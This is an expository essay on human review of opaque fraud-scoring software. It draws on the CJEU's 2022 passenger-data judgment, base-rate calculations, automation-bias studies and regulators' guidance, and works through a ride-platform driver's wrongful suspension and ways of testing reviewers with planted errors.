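In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union used part of this argument in *Ligue des droits humains*, case C-817/19 (CJEU, 2022). The case concerns passenger name records (PNR), the files that airlines keep on bookings, which include itineraries, contact details, payment information and baggage. Under the PNR Directive of 2016, airlines must send the records of everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a national Passenger Information Unit, which screens them for passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

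Belgium put the directive into national law in December 2016. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian association separate from the French group behind the Uber complaint, asked the country's Constitutional Court to annul that law. As *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains, Belgium lets associations bring such challenges without an affected individual. The Court of Justice, which received the Belgian court's questions in 2019, therefore ruled on the system's design rather than on any passenger's file.

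Software first compares each record with databases of wanted people and objects, and with criteria the unit set in advance. Such criteria might pick out a passenger on a common drug-trafficking route who bought a ticket at the last moment and paid in cash. If the software finds a match, a staff member must review the case individually before the unit may pass the name to the police or another authority.

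The judges knew that the first stage was often wrong. European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 showed that reviewers checking individual cases had rejected at least five out of six people the software identified. They considered the rest worth a closer look, so the figures don't show how many had done anything wrong. The court still upheld the directive, partly because a human reviews the software's results. It held that the suitability of the whole system "essentially depends" on that review working properly.

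The court then ruled out self-learning systems that can change their assessment criteria, or the weights of those criteria, without human intervention or review. Its first reason was that the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. Its second was that, if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the individual review may become redundant and the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

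Opacity doesn't obviously make the review redundant, since an officer could still read the booking and form an opinion. But deciding afresh only partly substitutes for knowing the program's grounds, because the court gives the reviewer two tasks. The first is to check whether there is reasonable suspicion against this passenger, which a fresh look at the evidence can establish. The second is to exclude discriminatory results, which requires some idea of why the program selected this passenger and not the next one.

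For the systems that remain lawful, the judgment sets conditions that would also suit a fraud team:

- The criteria must take account of facts in the passenger's favour as well as facts against.
- Reviewers need clear rules and objective criteria, and the unit must document their reviews.
- If the review finds no basis for reasonable suspicion, the unit may not pass on the match.
- If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.
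- Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. The authorities don't necessarily have to reveal the criteria at that stage.
- A court that hears the case must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs operate. So must the passenger, except where state security is at risk.

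### Readings of the judgment since 2022

Lawyers disagree about how much the court prohibited. Thönnes and Vavoula call the scope of the ban debatable (*Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains*, Verfassungsblog, 2023). Elsewhere, Thönnes reads it as a qualified ban on systems that both adapt without human intervention and are too opaque to allow an effective remedy. Gerards finds the key paragraph ambiguous and thinks it may allow machine learning under very strict conditions (*Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system*, Verfassungsblog, 2023).

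The difference matters because many learned models don't change after training. If a Passenger Information Unit wanted to use one of the following models, the judgment would probably apply like this:

| Model | Can it change its own criteria? | Can a reviewer see why it flagged someone? | Effect of the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-input formula, fixed after training | No | Yes | Probably allowed, if it meets the other conditions |
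| Large network, fixed after training | No | No | Outside the wording of the ban, but the concern about opacity applies |
| Large network that updates itself after each case | Yes | No | Prohibited |

The second row is the difficult one. Under a narrow reading, an authority could avoid the ban by switching off the model's updates, even though its reviewers would understand the matches no better. A reading based on the court's concern for review and remedies seems better, and would exclude that model too. The Dutch draft guidance on explaining automated decisions is similarly strict about opaque models outside border security.

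The judgment doesn't bind a ride platform, which doesn't screen passengers under the directive. The judgment's reasoning about review is still relevant to a driver, who has a right under the GDPR to contest a solely automated decision.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took up a related question eight months later under its own constitution. According to the headnotes of Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automated data analysis* (2023), any automated analysis of stored personal data interferes with the rights of the people concerned, and a more severe interference needs more justification. Brodowski (2024), in *The German Federal Constitutional Court’s 2023 Judgment on Automated Data Analysis*, lists the type of algorithm among the relevant factors, on a scale from simple searches to machine learning. On this approach, a more complex method requires more justification.

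Governments have been slow to apply the passenger-data judgment. The European Data Protection Board published its second set of recommendations, *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), almost three years after the ruling. According to the Maltese data-protection authority's summary, *EDPB adopts statement on the implementation of the PNR directive* (2025), the board still saw an urgent need to amend national laws.

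Critics also doubt that human review can do what the court expects. Thönnes and Vavoula point out that the judgment leaves member states to set the rules for reviewers and gives them little guidance. They question whether officials who face thousands of false matches can examine each one meaningfully. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) argues that the court overlooked automation bias, and Gerards warns that officers who rely on experience may simply replace the software's stereotypes with their own. These objections concern poor human review and don't make the software's unexplained output more trustworthy.

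### What a flag alone is worth

A reviewer who can't establish the grounds may be tempted to rely on the model's accuracy instead. Suppose the platform has 100,000 drivers, of whom 1% commit fraud. The model detects 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 2% of the honest drivers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No fraud | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
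| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 2,880 flags (31%) are correct. The supplier could truthfully advertise that the model classifies 97.9% of drivers correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly.

The flags are mostly wrong because honest drivers outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. People commit the *base-rate fallacy* when they judge a flag by the detection rate and forget how rare fraud is. If 5% of drivers were fraudsters, 70% of the flags would be right. If 0.1% were, about 4% of the flags would be right. To make 90% of the flags right at the original 1% fraud rate, the supplier would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

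Terrorists are far rarer among airline passengers than cheats are among drivers, so screening passengers is bound to produce many false matches. Thönnes and Vavoula report that somebody raised this at the hearing in the passenger-data case, but the court never addressed it or said how many false matches would be too many.

The driver's score of 0.83 does not contradict the figure of 31%, because the score predicts only the platform's label, whereas 31% is the rate of actual fraud among everyone the model flags. A reviewer would need to know the rate of actual fraud among drivers who score close to 0.83, which the supplier may never have measured.

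Writing the same result in odds makes it easier to add other evidence. Before the flag, the odds that a driver is a fraudster are 1 to 99. A flag is 45 times as likely for a fraudster as for an honest driver (90% divided by 2%), so the odds become 45 to 99, or 5 to 11. If the reviewer then finds a message that a fraudster is ten times as likely as an honest driver to have sent, the odds rise to 50 to 11, a probability of 82%.

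This multiplication works only for independent pieces of evidence. The model probably calculated the score from the same trips the reviewer is about to read. If the reviewer finds the routes suspicious and then adds the flag as further proof, they count the same detours twice. When the grounds are hidden, nobody can tell how much new information the flag adds.

How sure the platform needs to be also depends on what it plans to do. Suppose a week's suspension costs an honest driver €600, while suspending a fraudster for a week saves passengers €40. Suspending all 2,880 drivers would then cost honest drivers €1,188,000 and save passengers €36,000. Even if these losses and savings counted equally, a suspension would be worthwhile only when the probability of fraud exceeded 600 / (600 + 40), or about 94%. A 31% chance of fare fraud is a good reason to read a driver's file, but it is far too low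 to justify suspending them. The threshold for suspension would be much lower if the accusation were assault, because leaving a guilty driver on the road could do far more harm.

### Whether proven reliability is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argues that people can reasonably accept some judgements they cannot explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and that the way lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Careful testing can justify using such treatments. He says developers should likewise show that an opaque system is accurate for a particular task, and users should use it only for that task.

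If this is right, the third premise is too simple. A reviewer can still review something without learning the grounds, by checking whether independent tests found the model highly accurate and whether this driver's case resembles the tested ones. People already accept some measuring instruments on this basis, such as properly calibrated speed cameras in court.

Evidence of this quality rarely exists for fraud models. Engineers can test a speed camera with a car whose speed they already know, and researchers can count who recovers in a drug trial. But a platform's record of who committed fraud may come from staff who had seen the model's flag, so wrong flags may be recorded as correct. In a proper test, investigators would examine a random sample of flagged and unflagged drivers without knowing which were which. Even if they found fraud by all of 300 flagged drivers, the true share of wrong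 flags could still be about 1%. They would also need to repeat the test when conditions changed, because a model that had performed well may fail when, for example, a bridge closes.

A further difficulty with accusations is that a high probability may not be enough to justify them. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers sue one spectator, and these figures are their only evidence. The probability that this person didn't pay is 50.1%, which seems to meet the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", yet it would be unfair to find against someone for being in that crowd. If 90% of the spectators hadn't paid, the claim would be more probable, but there would still be no evidence about this particular spectator.

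Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) suggest that evidence like the attendance figures lacks *sensitivity*. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different if the accusation had been false. A witness who saw the spectator climb the fence would probably not have reported this if the spectator had bought a ticket, but the attendance figures would have been almost the same either way. An honest driver would probably have taken fewer detours, so a score based on detours has some sensitivity. A score based on a home address has none, because the employee would live in the same place whether or not she cheated.

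A reviewer who doesn't know the grounds can't tell which kind of score this is, even with good evidence of overall reliability. That is a strong reason to keep the first premise for accusations. London's view is more convincing where an error does the person little harm and is easy to correct, as when software only decides which files an investigator reads first.

### Whether people meet the same standard

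In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019), Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argue that critics expect more of machines than of people. They point out that nobody asks to inspect a judge's brain. People justify their decisions with ordinary reasons, such as what they believed and what they were trying to achieve. They conclude that explanations of software should aim for the same level, which they describe using Dennett's intentional stance.

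Human accounts of motives are also unreliable. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have mattered, virtually all denied it. A human fraud investigator might similarly give a driver's detours as the reason for suspicion when the driver's accent had made the difference.

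Smith and Miller (1978) objected that the conclusion was too broad, and argued that researchers should ask *when* people can report accurately on their mental processes, not whether they can. Shoppers choosing between identical stockings had no good reason to give, whereas an investigator who compares routes with traffic reports may remember well which comparison was decisive. But the stocking experiment still shows that a sincere explanation can be wrong, so a reviewer shouldn't treat an investigator's account as proof of the grounds either.

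The double-standard objection succeeds against anyone who would trust an unexplained judgement from a colleague but not from a machine. It doesn't help the platform defend the driver's suspension. If a human investigator wrote "I just have a feeling about this driver", a competent manager would ask for evidence or close the case, and treating the software equally means doing the same with its unexplained judgement.

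There are also reasons to demand more of software in some respects. One investigator's prejudice affects that investigator's cases, while a model applies the same weights to all 100,000 drivers. Software is also much easier to test, because a specialist can give a model paired files, whereas an investigator would remember the first of each pair. A supplier that refuses such tests is withholding evidence it could produce fairly easily, unlike a person who can't describe an intuition.

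### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for serious decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation produced afterwards can't be completely faithful to an opaque model, because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. She says developers should instead build models that people can read. She disputes the belief that this usually reduces accuracy, at least where the data consist of meaningful variables such as age or number of offences.

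Her main example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. A short list of rules predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. On Florida data, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial program, which can use more than 130 pieces of information.

A defendant can read this list and object to it, for instance because it treats young men as risks whatever they have done. A readable model gives people grounds they can dispute, but its simplicity doesn't make it fair or correct. The three-input fraud model is also easy to read, yet it adds 0.6 to the driver's log-odds for night work without a known justification.

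Simple models are harder to build for photographs, sound and long texts, where no single pixel or word means much by itself. A platform could have a language model extract facts from messages and pass them to a short list of rules. The reviewer could then check each extracted fact against the file, but could not find out why the language model missed something. Readable rules are also easier for fraudsters to evade.

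A platform should still try a readable model on its own data. Suppose that model detected 85% of fraudsters instead of 90%, with false alarms still at 2%. Among 100,000 drivers, the platform would miss another 50 fraudsters, and 30% of its flags would be right instead of 31%. To keep the opaque model, it would have to explain why catching those 50 justifies about 2,830 accusations that no reviewer can check. But a better model next year doesn't help a driver already suspended because of the opaque one.

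### A procedure for the reviewer

The reviewer can still decide the case by treating it as an ordinary investigation that started with a computer's suggestion. The order of the steps matters because a person who has seen "0.83, probable fraud" may read an innocent detour as evidence of fraud.

1. **Write down the accusation.** "High fraud score" isn't an accusation of anything. "The driver deliberately took longer routes to increase fares" is, and it shows what the platform has to establish: that the routes were longer without good reason, that they raised the fare and that the driver intended this.
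2. **Judge the raw evidence without the score.** A colleague removes the score and any earlier flags from the file. The reviewer looks for facts on both sides, as the passenger-data judgment requires of screening criteria, and writes a provisional conclusion.
3. **Open the score and use it as a lead.** If it points to a trip or pattern that the reviewer missed, the reviewer examines the underlying records. The score itself adds nothing to the case against the driver.
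4. **Hear the driver.** The platform sends the list of trips in question and asks what happened on them. A driver who hears only "fraud" can't know that a passenger's message from March would settle the matter.
5. **Choose an outcome and record the reasons.** The reviewer states which facts were decisive, how the driver's account affected the conclusion and whether anyone established the grounds of the score.

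The possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | When it applies | What happens to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | The evidence proves the accusation without the score | The sanction stays |
| Reverse | The evidence contradicts the accusation or is too weak to prove it | The account reopens and the platform removes the flag |
| Suspend judgement | A specific piece of missing evidence could settle the case, and someone can obtain it by a fixed date | The account stays open until then, unless there is a serious danger |

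If the missing evidence doesn't arrive by that date, the reviewer reverses the judgement. Otherwise a platform could leave a weak accusation in place by never finishing the investigation. The platform made the accusation and chose a supplier that won't explain it, so any remaining doubt should count against the platform.

Removing the flag is part of the remedy. Mike distinguishes being passed over in a single transaction from assessments that change someone's standing in a system and so determine later opportunities. An old flag can damage a driver's later opportunities if it lowers their priority for trips or is used in next year's score.

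At 40 minutes a file, the procedure would take 1,920 hours for 2,880 flags, about a year's work for one full-time employee. A platform that can't staff this could raise its threshold and flag fewer people, or use the flags only to choose whose records to sample. It shouldn't suspend all 2,880 people and review only those who know how to complain.

Deciding afresh also produces errors. Suppose the reviewers confirm the accusation against 80% of the 900 fraudsters and clear 90% of the 1,980 honest drivers. They would confirm 918 accusations, of which 720 (78%) would be right. That is much better than 31%, but 198 honest drivers would still lose their accounts and 180 fraudsters would keep theirs. The actual figures depend on how well people review, which only tests can establish.

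### The driver's case decided afresh

The reviewer starts with 200 trips and the accusation that the driver took long routes on purpose. The mapping software marked 36 of them, and the roadworks register accounts for the 12 that went around the closed bridge. The reviewer reads the records of the other 24:

| What the records show | Trips |
|---|---|
| The passenger asked for a stop or a different route | 8 |
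| Archived traffic data show a jam on the direct route | 7 |
| The fare was fixed in advance, so a longer route earned nothing | 7 |
| No explanation | 2 |

The seven fixed-fare trips are direct evidence about intention, because a driver who wanted to inflate fares would have had no reason to take a longer route on them. A model that received only the percentage of detours couldn't have taken this into account. The one passenger who complained about the fare was on one of the two unexplained trips.

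The reviewer provisionally concludes that the evidence doesn't prove fraud. The reviewer then opens the score, but it doesn't point to any other trips to check, because the supplier won't say what it was based on. The driver explains that the passenger who complained had asked to avoid the motorway, and that the other detour was a missed turn. The records confirm neither explanation, but two longer routes in 200 trips are weak evidence of a plan to cheat, so the reviewer reverses the suspension. The platform can still refund the passenger, because correcting a fare doesn't require finding that anyone was dishonest.

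The same score could lead to another outcome with different evidence. If the file contained a message in which the driver offered to split inflated fares with a friend, and the trips matched the message, the reviewer could confirm the accusation without learning why the model flagged the account. If 15 trips lacked an explanation and the mapping company could supply the missing traffic data within ten days, the reviewer would wait for the data before deciding and reopen the account in the meantime.

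The entry in the audit trail should read "accusation not proven; grounds of score not established". "System error" would be unsupported, since the model may have relied on the detours as its developers intended. The reviewer also can't tell the driver whether night work, a foreign name or a home address contributed to the suspension. If the supplier keeps refusing the tests that could answer this, the platform should stop letting the model suspend anyone.

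## Testing whether human review catches wrong judgements

The example assumed that reviewers would clear 90% of the honest drivers. Researchers have often found that people working with machine judgements are much worse than that at spotting errors. An operator can test its own reviewers. The easiest figure to collect is the share of machine judgements they change, but the operator can learn very little from it without other evidence.

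### What people do with a machine's verdict

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced dropped from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. All of the radiologists could see the images themselves, which makes this a fairly clear case of automation bias.

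Even when a risk score improves people's predictions, it can also change their decisions by changing how much weight they give to risk compared with other considerations. Green and Chen (2021) found this effect in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, in which 2,140 members of the public played the part of officials. Some decided whether to release defendants before trial, and others decided whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Risk scores made participants in the loan task more cautious, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. In the pretrial task, the scores made participants react more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

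These were lay people in a simulation, and a trained official might react less. Still, a fraud reviewer who sees 0.83 could estimate the chance of fraud accurately and think less about what a week without income does to an honest driver. Checking the reviewer's factual accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

Between 2014 and 2019, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories, using data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much help they could get. Staff could change the category, but Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015) reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* that they did so in fewer than one case in 100.

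Automation bias may explain some of this, but *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, 2022) found a simpler reason, which was that employees who disagreed with the software were afraid to overrule it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) recounts that a handbook told staff the system recorded every change. One employee remembered a trainer advising them not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, adds in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that workloads were excessive and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A course on automation bias would have done little to ease the employees' fear.

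Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government software. He argues that people mostly haven't shown they can do this oversight, so the policies do harm by letting an agency adopt a faulty system, point to the human overseer and avoid responsibility. He would require agencies to justify using the software at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start using it.

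His criticism is convincing against a policy that merely requires a human to be present, but some reviewers do catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to display some incorrect risk scores, creating a natural experiment. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could also compare the score with what the caller had told them, which a fraud reviewer who receives only the number cannot do.

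### Distrust of a system that is right

People can also reject good advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants chose to tie their pay to forecasts by either a statistical model or a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

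A fraud team could easily develop this attitude after discovering that the model flagged dozens of drivers because of one closed bridge. Reviewers may start to dismiss its flags in general, including a correct one about a driver who splits inflated fares with a friend. The driver benefits from that error, so nobody complains, and it is much less likely to be discovered than a wrongful suspension.

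*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy in decision tasks but tended to improve results when people had to create something. Where the AI was better than the person, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Wilson and colleagues infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but this doesn't follow, because a combination can be worse than the model alone and still much better than the person alone. The finding does mean that a platform can't assume that adding a reviewer improves its decisions.

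### Whether explanations help the reviewer

In the experiments, knowing why a model flagged somebody made reviewers better at noticing a bad reason only under certain conditions.

In *How Machine-Learning Recommendations Influence Clinician Treatment Selections*, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients who needed an antidepressant, some with a software recommendation. According to the EDPS, clinicians chose significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easy-to-understand explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 308 people, in which explanations made participants more likely to rely on a language model's answer whether it was right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers if the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted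 itself.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Their 731 participants looked for the way out of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations made them less likely to accept wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice much quicker to check. Participants seem to have weighed the effort of checking against the benefit, and they also checked more when the reward was bigger.

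These results are consistent if an explanation's usefulness depends on whether it makes the judgement quicker to check. "Irregular attendance patterns" sounds reasonable but gives a supervisor nothing to look up. A list of 36 trips with the route, the date and a link to the roadworks register lets a reviewer test the accusation in minutes. The operator should therefore judge an explanation by how many errors reviewers catch with it, rather than by how satisfied they are with it.

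Reviewers may need some training to find counterfactual explanations useful. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), eight sitting US state judges read a risk report on a defendant and made a decision, then saw how the recommendation would have changed with different facts and decided again. The explanations didn't change their decisions. At first the judges mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones. Once they understood, they ignored the hypothetical facts because their job was to judge the actual defendant. Such an explanation is more useful to a fraud reviewer, who can use it to decide which records to check first.

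### Four conditions for effective review

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an account by Sterz and colleagues (2024) in which a person oversees a system effectively only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

*Causal power* means that the reviewer can change the outcome. The Polish staff formally had this power. On a fraud team, it should extend beyond the single case, because a reviewer who finds that the map is missing a bridge needs some way to stop the software from suspending other drivers over the same error.

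*Epistemic access* means knowing enough to recognise an error. The reviewer of the driver's file needs to see the raw trip records and to know what a normal route through that town looks like.

*Self-control* means that reviewers are in charge of what they do and are not, for example, exhausted. EDPS describes this condition as agency, and stresses that operators must be able to override the system without fearing the consequences. Time pressure can also undermine self-control. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

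*Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly. This condition is the hardest to arrange, because employees get their idea of the job partly from their employer. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent them demands for repayment. Staff were formally responsible for checking the demands, but management set targets for the number issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

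EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre which suggests that reviewers' good intentions can't be assumed even without such targets. In the experiment, 1,400 professionals made recruitment and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system not designed to do so, and some received none. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests first. A similar result is likely on a platform whose fraud team reports to the manager responsible for reducing refunds.

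### How supervisors advise arranging the work

The Dutch authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists its requirements, including manageable workloads, genuine authority to override decisions and monitoring that covers override rates. The consultation draft from that March gives the practical detail. It mainly covers human intervention, the authority's term for people taking part before a decision takes effect, but the authority considers the same points relevant to a review afterwards.

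The draft warns about the order in which people see information, because whatever comes first tends to become the reference point for what follows. The colour of a score and the way cases are sorted can have a similar effect. If the system lists cases alphabetically by town, a person from Amsterdam may be more likely to face further investigation than one from Zoetermeer.

The authority sets no minimum time per case, because a serious decision needs longer than a trivial one, but it is wary of daily targets. If a platform gives two employees a month, or about 320 hours between them, to review 2,880 flags, they have less than seven minutes for each flag, compared with 40 minutes for the review described earlier.

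Reviewers need both the formal authority to correct the system and the practical ability to do so. In the draft's example, a manager can see that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to correct the system. Reviewers should not be punished for a mistaken override, though the organisation still has to be able to assess their work. According to the draft, monitoring can itself make people less willing to challenge the software. A team leader can reduce this risk by telling reviewers in advance what the platform measures, and by treating mistaken overrides and mistaken approvals alike.

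The authority also suggests including randomly chosen people whom the software did not flag among the cases for review. Reviewers then can't assume that every file contains something suspicious. This only works if the files don't show who was flagged. The platform should also think carefully before contacting anyone it had no reason to suspect.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) proposes a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review, and at least two people who independently examine any decision with serious effects. It also calls for periodic tests in which staff decide without the system. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and the EDPS doesn't offer it as proof of compliance.

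That caution is sensible. Most of this advice is plausible, and some of it has experimental support, but a platform could follow all of it and still leave most wrong suspensions in place. The Dutch authority told the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, that when software selected someone, meaningful human intervention did not always follow, or the Belastingdienst had not been able to demonstrate that it did.

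### Why the override rate proves so little

An override rate is the share of machine judgements that reviewers change. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate how likely domestic violence is in a given case. According to EDPS, outside auditors found that officers accepted the program's recommendation 95% of the time. An override rate of 5% could mean that the officers rarely thought for themselves or that the system was rarely wrong.

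On the ride platform, the same override rate would be far too low. Because fraud is rare, 1,980 of the platform's 2,880 flags are wrong. Reviewers who override 5% of the flags change 144 of them. Even if all 144 changes are correct, 1,836 honest drivers remain suspended. If 99% of the flags had been right, only 29 would have been wrong, and reviewers who changed 144 would have reinstated at least 115 fraudsters.

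A high rate is no more informative. Compare the following teams, each of which reviews all 2,880 flags:

| How the team decides | Flags overridden | Honest drivers still suspended | Fraudsters reinstated | Upheld accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides 5%, always correctly | 144 | 1,836 | 0 | 33% |
| Clears 90% of honest drivers and 20% of fraudsters | 1,962 | 198 | 180 | 78% |
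| Draws 1,980 names at random and clears them | 1,980 | 619 | 619 | 31% |

The careful team and the lottery override almost the same share of flags, 68% and 69%. The lottery overrides exactly as many flags as there are errors, but the accusations it upholds are no more reliable than the original flags.

The overturn rate also depends on which cases reach a reviewer. Suppose the platform reviews a suspension only when the driver asks. If 288 drivers ask and 125 of them, all honest, get their accounts back, the platform can report that reviewers overturned 43% of the cases they saw. But those 125 cases are only 4.3% of all the flags, and 1,855 honest drivers are still suspended.

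The figure is still useful. A sudden drop after a change of manager or a new daily target is a good reason to look closer, and so is a large difference between two reviewers with similar cases. A persistently high rate suggests a problem with the software. The EDPS holds that a system which needs frequent human correction to work properly should not be used until someone has fixed it. But if a manager sets a target for the rate, reviewers will probably meet it, since they can always reverse a few more easy cases.

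### Planting errors

Testers can measure how many errors reviewers catch only if they know where the errors are. Airports add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage and tell screeners immediately whether they noticed them. The Dutch draft recommends a similar method called mystery shopping, in which the organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs. The EDPS recommends doing this regularly, as long as it doesn't harm the people concerned or the operators' performance.

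The platform could copy 50 old files on drivers cleared by a thorough investigation, insert a wrong accusation into each copy, and mix the copies with the normal cases. Some might contain another driver's trips, and others might contain detours around a closed bridge. The copies must not be connected to live accounts, so that a reviewer's mistake doesn't suspend anyone. Reviewers should know that these tests take place, but not which files are tests.

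Suppose reviewers catch 20 of the 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 40%, but with so few files the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%, so reviewers might be missing nearly three-quarters of such errors or fewer than half. If they catch 25 in the next test, the improvement could easily be due to chance. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 33% and 47%.

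A catch rate can mislead for the same reason as an override rate. A team that reverses 40% of files at random will also catch about 20 of the 50 errors, and a team that reverses everything will catch them all. The test therefore also needs 50 files in which investigators proved fraud. If the reviewers reverse 20 of those too, they are doing no better than chance at identifying who cheated. If they reverse only two, they can tell the difference but are too reluctant to overrule the software.

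The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, discusses this problem for software security, where one program writes code and another checks it, and the reasoning carries over to a model and its reviewers. Let b be the chance that the model wrongly flags an honest driver with a particular kind of file, and t the chance that a reviewer then upholds the flag. The share of honest drivers who end up wrongly suspended is:

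P(wrongly suspended) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E stands for the average over all honest drivers' files. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the files that confuse the model also tend to confuse the reviewer, which is likely, since a complicated route is hard for both. Suppose half of the 99,000 honest drivers have simple files, on which the model errs 1% of the time, and half have complicated ones, on which it errs 3% of the time. The platform planted 25 errors in each kind:

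| Kind of file | Planted errors caught | The model's own wrong flags | Wrong flags the reviewers would reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 15 of 25 (60%) | 495 | 297 |
| Complicated | 5 of 25 (20%) | 1,485 | 297 |
| All | 20 of 50 (40%) | 1,980 | 594 (30%) |

The reviewers catch 40% of the planted errors but would catch only 30% of the real ones, because three-quarters of the real errors are in complicated files. In the formula, multiplying the average error rate by the average miss rate gives 2% × 60% = 1.2%. The covariance adds 0.2 points, for a total of 1.4%. Among 99,000 drivers, that is 1,386 wrongful suspensions that survive review.

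Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. Here the result is 70% divided by 60%, or about 1.17. A value of 1 would mean that reviewers miss both kinds equally often. To calculate this ratio, the platform has to find some of the model's own errors, which it could do by having investigators who know neither the score nor the first reviewer's decision examine a random sample of closed cases. EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate, which would be 288 of the 2,880 flags, and wants samples to include different outcomes. A sample of upheld suspensions alone would not include any fraudster whom the reviewers had wrongly reinstated.

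### Recording a judgement before the score

Planted errors measure how often reviewers fail, but not whether the software caused the failure. A reviewer who upholds a wrong accusation may have deferred to the score, or may have misread the routes and would have made the same mistake without the score. If reviewers record a provisional conclusion before opening the score and a second one afterwards, the platform can distinguish between these explanations.

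Suppose it does this with 400 flagged files for which investigators have established the truth:

| | Driver was honest (200 files) | Driver cheated (200 files) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the score | 160 | 130 |
| Changed from wrong to correct | 5 | 45 |
| Changed from correct to wrong | 50 | 5 |
| Correct after seeing the score | 115 | 170 |

Showing reviewers the score hardly changes overall accuracy, which falls from 290 correct answers to 285, but these totals don't show the harm to honest drivers. Reviewers who had correctly cleared an honest driver changed their answer to match the score in 50 of 160 cases. With the platform's real mixture of 1,980 honest drivers and 900 fraudsters, showing the score would keep about 445 more honest drivers suspended and catch 180 more fraudsters. Given how much a suspension harms an honest driver, the platform should hide the score from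 reviewers.

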